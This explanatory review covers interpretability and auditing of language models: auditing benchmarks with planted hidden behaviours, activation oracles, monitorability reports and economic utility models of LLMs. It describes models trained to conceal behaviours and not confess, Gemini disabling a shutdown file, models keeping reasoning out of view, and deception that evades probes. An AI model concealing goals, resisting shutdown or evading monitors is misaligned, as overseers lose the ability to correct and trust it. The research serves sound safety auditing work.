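The game is good evidence that auditors benefit from more access, though a single team may also fail through bad luck. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps them. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, which openly described the reward model's supposed errors. A team with the data but no autoencoder might have done as well.

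In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess. Combining the behaviours and methods produced 56 models.

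An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any was right. They ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts that the model had continued | 58.0% |
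| Many messages that the model had written in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Reports from a general set of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual ways, without examining its internals. The model may then reveal something it has learned to hide, if it hides it only when answering as an assistant. These techniques helped when a second AI model wrote and ran a large variety of prompts and gave the agent the results, but not when the agent had to use them by itself, where success rates were about 35%.

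Tools that read or change activations did less well. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Five such tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations, and tools that had helped elsewhere often made results worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Marks and colleagues had also planted their goal partly with documents, so their game may have unusually favoured methods that look inside a model.

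The agent was part of the problem. Some tools produced good clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent used those tools too little, could not tell the clues from noise, or failed to guess correctly from them. A skilled person might do better. The autoencoder also worked on activations from 50 general prompts, which may contain no trace of a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

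The scores do not measure how useful any of these tools would be for a real release. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor who does not know whether a model has a hidden flaw also needs to know how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there.

The advantage of tools that work from outside the model may also depend on how often the test models state their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditing agent found it without looking inside the model (rank correlation 0.79). Outside methods would probably do worse than they do on these benchmarks if a model never revealed its bias, which is the case that worries auditors most, but inside methods would not necessarily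 do better.

### Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

An auditor given a list of active features still has to work out what they mean together. Some newer methods produce sentences instead. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An auditor might ask it what the other model is trying to achieve at a certain point in a conversation.

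In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words without needing a question, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with text in place of the list of features.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, activation oracles were among the best of the tools that used activations. The auditing agent succeeded more often with them than with chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, but the oracles did worse overall than the best tools that did not use the model's internals.

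The main danger is that these methods can invent things. An oracle is a language model, so it can answer fluently even when the activation doesn't contain the information it was asked for, and a plausible guess may look like a correct reading. Sheshadri and colleagues queried the oracle five times at each position in the text. Agreement between the answers would offer some reassurance, but an oracle can repeat the same mistake.

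Reconstruction gives natural language autoencoders a built-in check, but only on the description as a whole. If an activation represents a worried doctor and a drug but not Ohio, the description "a worried doctor in Ohio is asking about a drug" may still produce a good reconstruction, even though the first model added Ohio. The two models might also come to use certain words as a private code, so that the description gives the second model the right information but misleads a human reader.

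An auditor can still use such descriptions as hypotheses. If an oracle's answer suggests that a model favours a country, the auditor can ask the model about that country in many ways, or suppress the corresponding direction and see whether the model's answers change. The evidence for the conclusion is then the test result, not the oracle's answer.

### When reading the model's reasoning is enough

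Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it. Google DeepMind's team did this when its model Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being switched off. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been told that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the file that controlled the shutdown, occasionally even when asked to allow the shutdown.

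This looked like a desire for self-preservation, which would be serious for a company that wants to be able to turn its models off. The team could have searched for the cause in the activations, but that would have taken substantial resources with a model this large. They first read the model's reasoning and found that the model was confused. It had been told to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. The researchers then changed the instructions to state that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. After that, the model always complied.

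A model's written reasoning is not enough to establish the cause of its behaviour. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, for example, did not match what it had computed. In the shutdown case, the reasoning suggested a hypothesis and the changed instructions tested it, so the change mattered as much as the reading. The result explains this behaviour in this setting, and the developers could act on it without knowing anything about features or circuits.

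The approach depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring might become harder. AISI is particularly interested in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence.

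*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that by December many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out any working. They are also better at keeping particular things out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they measure what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

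As companies build stronger models, the models may keep getting better at reasoning without writing, even if nobody trains them to. If a model could have worked out its response to the shutdown without writing anything, Google DeepMind's team would have had no reasoning to read. Evidence from activations would then be more useful than it is now. But AISI does not think other methods can fully replace written reasoning yet, and the results of the auditing games support this view.

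### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Most of these audits needed access that only the developer had. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside organisations whose staff would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, Transluce, the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Goodfire, where Cammarata works.

Only Goodfire's assessment focuses mainly on model internals. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment. The other three will look mostly at behaviour, written reasoning and training records. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind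 such an attempt. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company. These concerns matter little if the aim is to help developers find faults, but they do matter to someone outside OpenAI who wants to use the findings to decide whether to rely on its models.

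The conditions of an audit also limit what outsiders can learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment. Its staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from the report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

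Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This includes models awaiting release, so the public could not read Transluce's findings about a model while OpenAI was deciding whether to release it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that Sam Altman had promised outside researchers that level of access.

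An earlier project suggests what Goodfire's researchers can do with enough access. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had studied the later stages of training for one of Ai2's open models. Goodfire predicted how training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested specific fixes that kept the model's other improvements. The developer of a faulty loan model would need something similar. Anyone could have attempted this work because Ai2 publishes its training data and methods, but OpenAI decides who may attempt it on its own models.

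## Economic models of choice and why they are hard to connect to large networks

Safety researchers who audit an AI model often want to know what it is trying to achieve. Economists answer the same question about people without looking inside their heads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an economist's model as specifying preferences, beliefs and constraints, and an assumption about how different people's choices fit together.

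Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. Someone shows that the model counts a default as five times as bad as a repayment is good, and that it puts the risk of default at 20% for anyone who has recently missed a payment. The average result of approving such an applicant is then

80% × 1 − 20% × 5 = −0.2

so the model should refuse. A loan officer could work out many other decisions from the same two kinds of number. This would be a short explanation that people could use, if it described the network.

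### Utilities and choice rates

People do not always make the same choice when they face the same options, and neither do language models, which pick their words partly at random. A random utility model allows for this. It gives each option a number, called its utility, and makes a choice more likely the higher the option's number. In the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

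P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose a network chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The first rate implies that A's utility is about 2 higher than B's, and the second implies that B's is about 1 higher than C's. A's utility must then be about 3 higher than C's, so the formula predicts that the network will choose A over C 95% of the time. Only the differences matter, so utilities of 3, 1 and 0 fit these rates as well as 103, 101 and 100 do.

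The prediction for A and C could fail. If the network chose A over C only 60% of the time, no three utilities would fit all three rates. The test is much harder to pass with more options. With 500 options, the same 500 utilities have to fit the rates for all 124,750 pairs.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a test of this size on 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, then asked again with the order reversed. Their version of the random utility model uses bell curves instead of the formula above, and gives each outcome its own amount of randomness as well as its own utility.

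The larger the model, the better a single list of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

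Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. For example, those for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced in a model. In larger models, the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The researchers concluded that these models represent utilities internally, although a successful probe does not show that a model uses them to choose.

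Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) took a more traditional approach in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They had open models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A player who cared only about money would keep everything, but most models offered close to half.

The researchers explained this with a standard model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player's utility is their own money minus a penalty for any inequality. Each dollar a player gives away reduces their lead by two dollars, so they share equally only if the penalty is more than 50 cents per dollar of lead. The estimated penalty for the language models was larger than is typical for people in experiments.

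Cook and colleagues use "want" in their title as shorthand for how models respond to incentives, norms and context. They also found that the model of inequality aversion was less successful as a guide when they presented the same decision in a different way.

### Reading utilities from a model's scores

Economists normally have to infer utilities from choices. With a language model they can also look at the scores it gives to each possible next word. Software converts these scores into probabilities by a rule called softmax. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B" and the setting for randomness has its standard value, the rule is

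P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the random utility formula with scores in place of utilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used it to measure how financial risk affects the answers of twelve models. They read the scores of seven open models directly. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated the same quantities mainly from repeated answers.

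Each prompt offered two investments, with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary. The researchers then fitted the utility

U = expected return − β × (expected return² + standard deviation²)

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. A second number describes how strongly a difference in utility affects the scores. Consider a safe investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The risky one's utility is higher by 5 − 875β. With the fitted values for Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, where β is about 0.003, the model should choose the risky investment roughly 80% of the time. With those for GPT-4o, where β is about 0.007, it should do so only about 40% of the time.

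The formula accounted for 89–98% of the variation in the open models' score differences after the researchers corrected for the order of the options. Every model showed some risk aversion. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability.

The models also did badly on two other tests. In the first, A and B were the same investment, so an unbiased model would have chosen each label half the time, but most models strongly favoured one. The second added a third investment worse than both of the others. This should not affect how a model compares the original two, but it often did. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models' average scores ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12. A single comparison scores 0.12 if the third option changes the odds between the other two about fifteenfold.

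The exact match between softmax and the random utility formula is less significant than it sounds, because it comes from how language models turn scores into words and would also hold for a network with random weights. After "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a higher score than "Rome", but nobody would call this a preference for Paris. Buchanan and Foster accept that the match alone does not establish stable preferences, so they tested whether the scores stayed consistent across prompts. The scores are also the final output of the network's computation, so a formula that fits them does not explain how the network produced them.

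### Preferences that did not work as incentives

If utilities describe what a model is trying to achieve, they should also predict its behavior when it is not choosing from a list. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven language models would do better work for outcomes they preferred.

They first fitted utilities separately for each model in four areas. Three concerned saving lives, with outcomes that differed by nationality, religion or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs they had left out of the fit. The lowest figure for any combination of model and area was 88.9%.

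Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two results without seeing the promised outcomes. The experiment produced 8,400 pairs.

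To make sure that the models could do better and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

| First version | Second version | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
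| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A highly preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the effort instruction improved it in 25 of them. A bigger gap between the two utilities did not improve the work either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not lead to better work than a competition with no stated reward. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays did not change the result.

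The fitted utilities therefore predicted choices well but were useless for predicting effort. This does not prove that the models have no goals. A model may not believe that the sponsor exists, or its training may have taught it to respond to instructions about quality and ignore offers of rewards. A human translator who cares a great deal about saving lives might not translate any better for a promised donation. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

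Other behaviour follows preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive it. Utilities and behaviour therefore don't always diverge, but nobody has a rule for predicting where they will.

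It also appears when models play games with other players. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure concern for other people, equality and the environment. In these tests, the models weighted a partner's payoff roughly as much as their own and placed a high value on the environment.

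The same models then played three games in which their own payoff conflicted with these concerns. In one, players share a resource that they can exhaust by taking too much. Judging by their choices, the models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff and much less weight to the environment than in the tests. They also earned more than their test answers predicted. An auditor who had relied on the tests would have expected much more generous behaviour.

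### What a theorem about utility proves

Economists' representation theorems show that if choices are consistent enough, a utility function can describe them. The simplest one applies to a finite list of options and requires that the chooser can compare any two of them and that its preferences never go round in a circle. If both conditions hold, there is a utility function that ranks the options in the same order as the chooser does. The theorem doesn't show that a network whose choices meet these conditions contains such a function.

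The proof assigns each option a utility equal to the number of other options it beats. If A beats B, then A also beats everything that B beats, so A's utility is higher. A stronger theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern adds further conditions to cover gambles, and produces utilities whose averages rank the gambles correctly.

In the simple proof, the person studying the choices does the counting, and the chooser need not count anything. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet can compare any two words, and its choices never form a cycle, so the theorem gives it a utility function in which apples rank above pears. The theorem correctly shows that the program chooses as if it valued apples more, but doesn't show that it does so only by comparing letters.

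Consistent choices are still some evidence about mechanism. A network can hardly have memorised separate answers to 124,750 questions about pairs, so it probably computes something for each outcome that puts them all on a common scale. The alphabet program also uses a common scale, alphabetical order, but that scale has nothing to do with value, and ranking an apple first would not make the program do more to get one. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond consistency to learn what a network's scale represents and what else it affects.

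### Image classifiers as inattentive decision-makers

An earlier attempt to explain networks with economics shows that a model can fit well and still leave much out. *Behavioral Economics Approach to Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) studied networks that sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats and dogs, and reported that the networks behave just like rationally inattentive decision-makers.

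Rational inattention is the economist Christopher Sims's idea that people decide how carefully to look because attention is costly. A shopper may compare car prices for weeks but buy chewing gum without checking the price. For classifiers, the utility function measures how good it is to give each label to each class of image, and the cost of attention represents the effort of training a network to tell the classes apart.

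The researchers used an existing test with two conditions. First, no network should be able to gain by changing all its answers of one kind, for example by answering "dog" whenever it now answers "cat". Second, no network should be able to gain by switching to another network's way of telling images apart, once the cost is included. The networks pass if some set of utilities and costs meets both conditions; otherwise, they are not maximising utility in this sense.

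The test needs at least two networks, because any cost of attention fits a single network. When networks pass, many utility functions usually fit their answers equally well, so the test cannot show that a network has any particular one.

The test uses only a table for each network showing how often it gives each label to images of each class. It doesn't use the weights, or even individual images. Any system with the same table would get the same result, whether it recognised cats by their ears or by the sofas they sit on.

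Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that their description replaces hundreds of thousands of weights with a few hundred numbers. The description is much smaller than the network, but no smaller than the behaviour it explains. With ten classes, the basic test assigns each network 100 utilities and one cost, while the table of the network's answers has 100 entries. The utilities may still be useful, for instance to compare how much a network gains by avoiding different mistakes. But they are an interpretation of the table of answers and do not explain how the network processes a picture.

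### Choices that change with the prompt

A utility function is useful only if it stays the same when irrelevant details change, and with language models it often does not. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on choices in which one option was a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical reasons. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. Even paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised the rate by 36%.

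Cook and colleagues found that models playing the dictator game became more selfish when the prompt presented the division of money as a currency exchange, and that changing from the first person to the third also affected their choices. The disturbing exchange rates between lives also depend on how they are measured. An online post, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, quotes Mazeika as saying that the rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering.

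Different types of question can also give different utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models to judge flights, hotel rooms and rented flats on behalf of someone who had described their preferences. It found that a single utility function, measured in dollars, could not reproduce the answers to all the types of question.

Some changes in choice are reasonable. A travel assistant should choose differently for a customer who wants the cheapest flight, and people also spend more freely on treats. Economists can account for this by letting utilities depend on the situation, but each addition makes the explanation longer. With ten ways of wording a question, 500 options would need up to 5,000 utilities. If every prompt had its own utilities, the economic model would fit perfectly but only repeat the choices it was meant to explain, and it could not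 predict what the network would do with a new prompt.

### One network, several characters

A utility function describes an agent's preferences, and a language model can play many agents. A chatbot answers as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make it take on another persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured which tasks two open models preferred under different personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with the assistant's.

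This makes it unclear whose preferences the utilities describe. A single agent with its own preferences may be playing all the characters, as an actor does. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all the personas shared and found no clear sign of them. Their experiments covered only a few personas, so such preferences might still exist.

The assistant's utilities may be enough for a company that uses only the default assistant. An auditor who worries that an unusual prompt could bring out a different character would also need to know which prompts do this and what each character prefers, and no list of utilities contains that information.

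Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also warn economists not to treat AI systems like the agents in economics textbooks. Training optimises these systems, but developers cannot fully specify what they want, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. Researchers know little about whether AI systems have stable beliefs or how they revise them.

### Different computations behind the same utilities

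Even if a network had one stable set of utilities, many different computations could produce it. Economists who study people have a similar problem, which they call identification. Several explanations may fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is true.

The bank's loan model could refuse applicants who have missed a payment because it estimates their risk of default at 20% and counts a default as five times as bad as a repayment is good. But it would also refuse them if it estimated the risk at 10% and counted a default as ten times as bad, because 90% × 1 − 10% × 10 = −0.1. A developer cannot tell from the refusals alone which explanation is right. In the first case, the model's risk estimate may be too high, and the developer could correct it with better data. In the second, the developer would have to change how the model weighs losses.

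In games, a choice can have even more explanations. A model that cooperates may care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or misjudge what the other player will do. A model that seems selfish may not plan far enough ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, such as short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional random choices. This predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. But these extra terms also describe only behaviour, and a network could produce what looks like short-sighted planning in many ways.

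Some models may not be weighing the options at all. Cook and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often identified well-known economic games and referred to the published results. A model that does this is more like an economics student answering an exam question than a player who cares about the money. Its answers might fit a utility function perfectly, but that function would describe what the model had learned about the game in training.

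A probe does not necessarily solve the problem. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that if a model usually prefers maths problems, a probe can predict its preferences by detecting maths rather than value. Researchers can test for this by changing the context so that the model prefers something else. A probe that detects maths will then make wrong predictions, while one that detects value should predict the new preferences.

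### Swapping a utility between two prompts

Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses something like a utility by changing the activations they think represent it. Suppose again that the fitted utilities of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0. In one prompt, the network chooses between B and C, and picks B 73% of the time. In another, it chooses between A and C. The researchers replace the activations they think represent B's utility in the first prompt with those for A's utility from the second.

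If those activations are the utility, the network should pick B 95% of the time, because the difference between the two options has risen from 1 to 3. It should also still represent the option as B. If B is a holiday in Norway and A is one in Italy, the network should choose Norway more often and still describe B as a trip to see fjords. If it describes Rome instead, the researchers have copied the option's identity, either along with its value or instead of it.

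Causal abstraction uses this kind of test, and Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced Texas with California. For the result to be convincing, copying a utility from an unrelated option with the same value, such as a concert, should make no difference. The swap should also work with new options and new wordings, and it should use a simple linear map, because a more complex map could compute the utility itself. If researchers claim that the utility also motivates the model, the swap should change how well the model works for a reward.

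Gilg and colleagues have come closest to this. They asked models to choose which of two tasks to carry out, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000. They then fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics that the researchers had left out of its training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

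The probe also followed changes in preference. With a prompt such as "you adore cheese", it gave tasks about cheese higher scores, in line with what the model then chose. It normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but this order reversed under the evil persona. A second probe, trained on a separate model's representation of the same text, did not show this reversal, so the content of the conversation alone seems unlikely to explain it.

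The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The probe's direction also controlled the choices of six other personas, which suggests that the personas share part of the mechanism even though their preferences differ.

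This is much stronger evidence of an internal link than consistent choices or an accurate probe. It shows that something in Gemma's activations both reflects how much the model favours a task and can determine which task it picks. But steering pushes the activations up or down until the choice changes, so it does not show that the ordinary difference between two tasks produces the ordinary choice rate. A swap could test that against a predicted rate, such as 95%.

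It is also uncertain what the direction represents. It distinguished true statements from false ones, and steering along it could make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. It may therefore represent something broader than a preference between tasks, such as whether something is good or appropriate in the current context. Even if it represents utility, researchers would have found only a variable near the point of decision. Most of the computation leading to it, from a task's description to its value, would remain unexplained.

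### How much a simple model can predict

Economists often defend their models without claiming that the models describe how people think. In 1953, Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiards player. We can predict the player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, although no player does. By this standard, a utility model of a network is good if it predicts the network's behavior well, whatever happens inside the network.

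To judge how well a model predicts, it helps to know how well any model could. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2022, which Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains. It compares the model's error with that of a naive rule and with the lowest error that any rule could achieve from the same information:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest possible error)

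If the naive rule has an error of 0.50, the model 0.20 and the best possible rule 0.10, the model achieves 0.30 of a possible 0.40 reduction in error. Its completeness is therefore 75%. To reduce the error below 0.10, researchers would need new information, such as how the experimenter worded the question.

By this measure, simple economic models of people can do very well. Liang lists several kinds of experiment where they predict almost as well as flexible machine-learning methods, including experiments on how people value simple lotteries and how often they cooperate in a repeated game. These models have only a few adjustable numbers, each with a clear meaning.

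Completeness measures how well a model predicts outputs, not how much of the mechanism it explains. A model can score 100% and be wrong about everything between the input and the output. The score also applies only to one kind of data. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's utilities had an error of 5.6% on new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. If the lowest possible error was 2%, their completeness was about 93%, but the same utilities could not predict the quality of an essay.

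Liang therefore recommends two further checks. The first is whether the model is restrictive, because a model that could fit almost any data explains little by fitting this data. The rational inattention test with a single network fails this check completely. The second is whether the model works in settings it was not fitted to, because a model that predicts moderately well in many settings can be more valuable than one that predicts very well in only one.

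Although the 15 tests failed to predict what the AI models did in the three games, Abels and colleagues found that a choice model fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. They reused both the fitted preferences and the terms for imperfect decision-making unchanged. A developer who wants to know how an AI agent will share resources may therefore learn more from watching it play a similar game than from asking what it prefers.

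Someone who uses a language model to choose investments could benefit in the same way. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a bad option changed how strongly models favoured one investment over another but seldom changed which one they preferred, so the effect matters mainly when two investments are almost equally attractive. An investor could measure a model's attitude to risk, compare it with their own and, if the two differ, choose another model or have this one retrained. When the researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, its choices matched both targets closely.

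None of this requires a utility inside the network. The regulator in Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's theory also needs only a good summary of the lender's model, not a description of its parts. But if a summary predicts well without matching the mechanism, there is little reason to expect it to keep predicting well when the situation changes. The investor can deal with this by testing the model on the kinds of investment and the wording they plan to use, and repeating the tests after every update. An auditor who wants to know how a model would act in a situation that nobody can safely test needs evidence that the utilities correspond to something the network uses.

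## The arguments over which goal to pursue

The case for complete explanations is strongest in situations that nobody can safely test. Tests show how a system has behaved, while an explanation of its mechanism might show how it would behave in a new situation. Most people who defend narrower aims accept this, but they doubt that anyone can produce a complete explanation in time, or that an explanation has to be complete to be useful.

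### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao gives two main reasons for trying to understand networks fully. One is that behaviour alone may not show which explanation of a model is right, because a model that secretly works against its developers may act exactly like an honest one. Gao compares this to finding a fault in a program. Adding lines that print a few values gives little information each time and may mislead the programmer. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program's memory as it runs, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

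Shah replied that a plan for better debugging would look quite different from a plan for full understanding. The comparison supports Shah, since programmers use debuggers on software that no single person fully understands. The closest counterpart to a debugger in interpretability is a method like Anthropic's circuit tracing, which follows one answer at a time. But a debugger shows variables that a programmer has already named, and nobody has reliable names for most of what a network computes. Building a good debugger for networks may therefore require much of the basic research that Gao wants.

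Gao's other reason is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will probably be very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works can expect it to keep working for longer, or can at least expect some warning before it fails. Gao compares a method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by changing settings until the fault disappeared, so nobody knows which later change will bring it back.

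Nanda's team draws a different lesson from Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked although nobody knew how the model recognised tests. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team argues that trying methods on the most capable models available is one of the best ways to predict which will work on later models. This is a good answer if researchers would notice when a method fails. But if a later model recognised tests in a new way without mentioning them, steering might stop working while the test results still looked good. Gao's argument is strongest for hidden failures like this.

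The two sides also disagree about how much current knowledge will carry over to future systems. Google DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if AGI arrives soon. If AGI turns out to be very different from these models, the team thinks almost all experimental safety research will lose value, including much mechanistic work. Shah is closer to Gao here, and thinks many ambitious projects are more likely to apply to very different systems. The evidence is mixed. Even two small networks trained on the same arithmetic task can use different methods, so an explanation of one may be wrong for the other. General ideas should last longer, but Cammarata has since disputed superposition, which the DeepMind team gave as an example of a lasting topic.

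A commenter on Gao's essay argues that developers who use a deception probe to guide training reward any model that deceives without setting off the probe. Consulting the probe only between rounds of development should produce such models more slowly than training directly against it, but the pressure to hide deception remains. The commenter expects fuller understanding to withstand more of this pressure, because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of its visible sign. That expectation is plausible but untested. ARC has a similar worry about training against its own estimates.

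### Amodei's race and Anthropic's target

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent public case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that many of AI's risks come from not knowing how it works. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour they cannot predict. They can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, only by trying it. People also disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, partly because nobody can look inside a model and see whether it is planning to.

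Amodei's long-term goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan highly likely to find a wide range of problems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to try to correct any problems, and scan it again. In April 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more interpretability research, and for export controls on chips that might give democratic countries an extra year or two. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

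This target is less demanding than a complete account, since a scan could find most problems while leaving much of the network unexplained. But published results at the end of 2026 are far from meeting it. In the AuditBench comparison, the best tools did not look inside the model, and even they often missed a planted behaviour. Anthropic's lists of features are also very incomplete. Amodei wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

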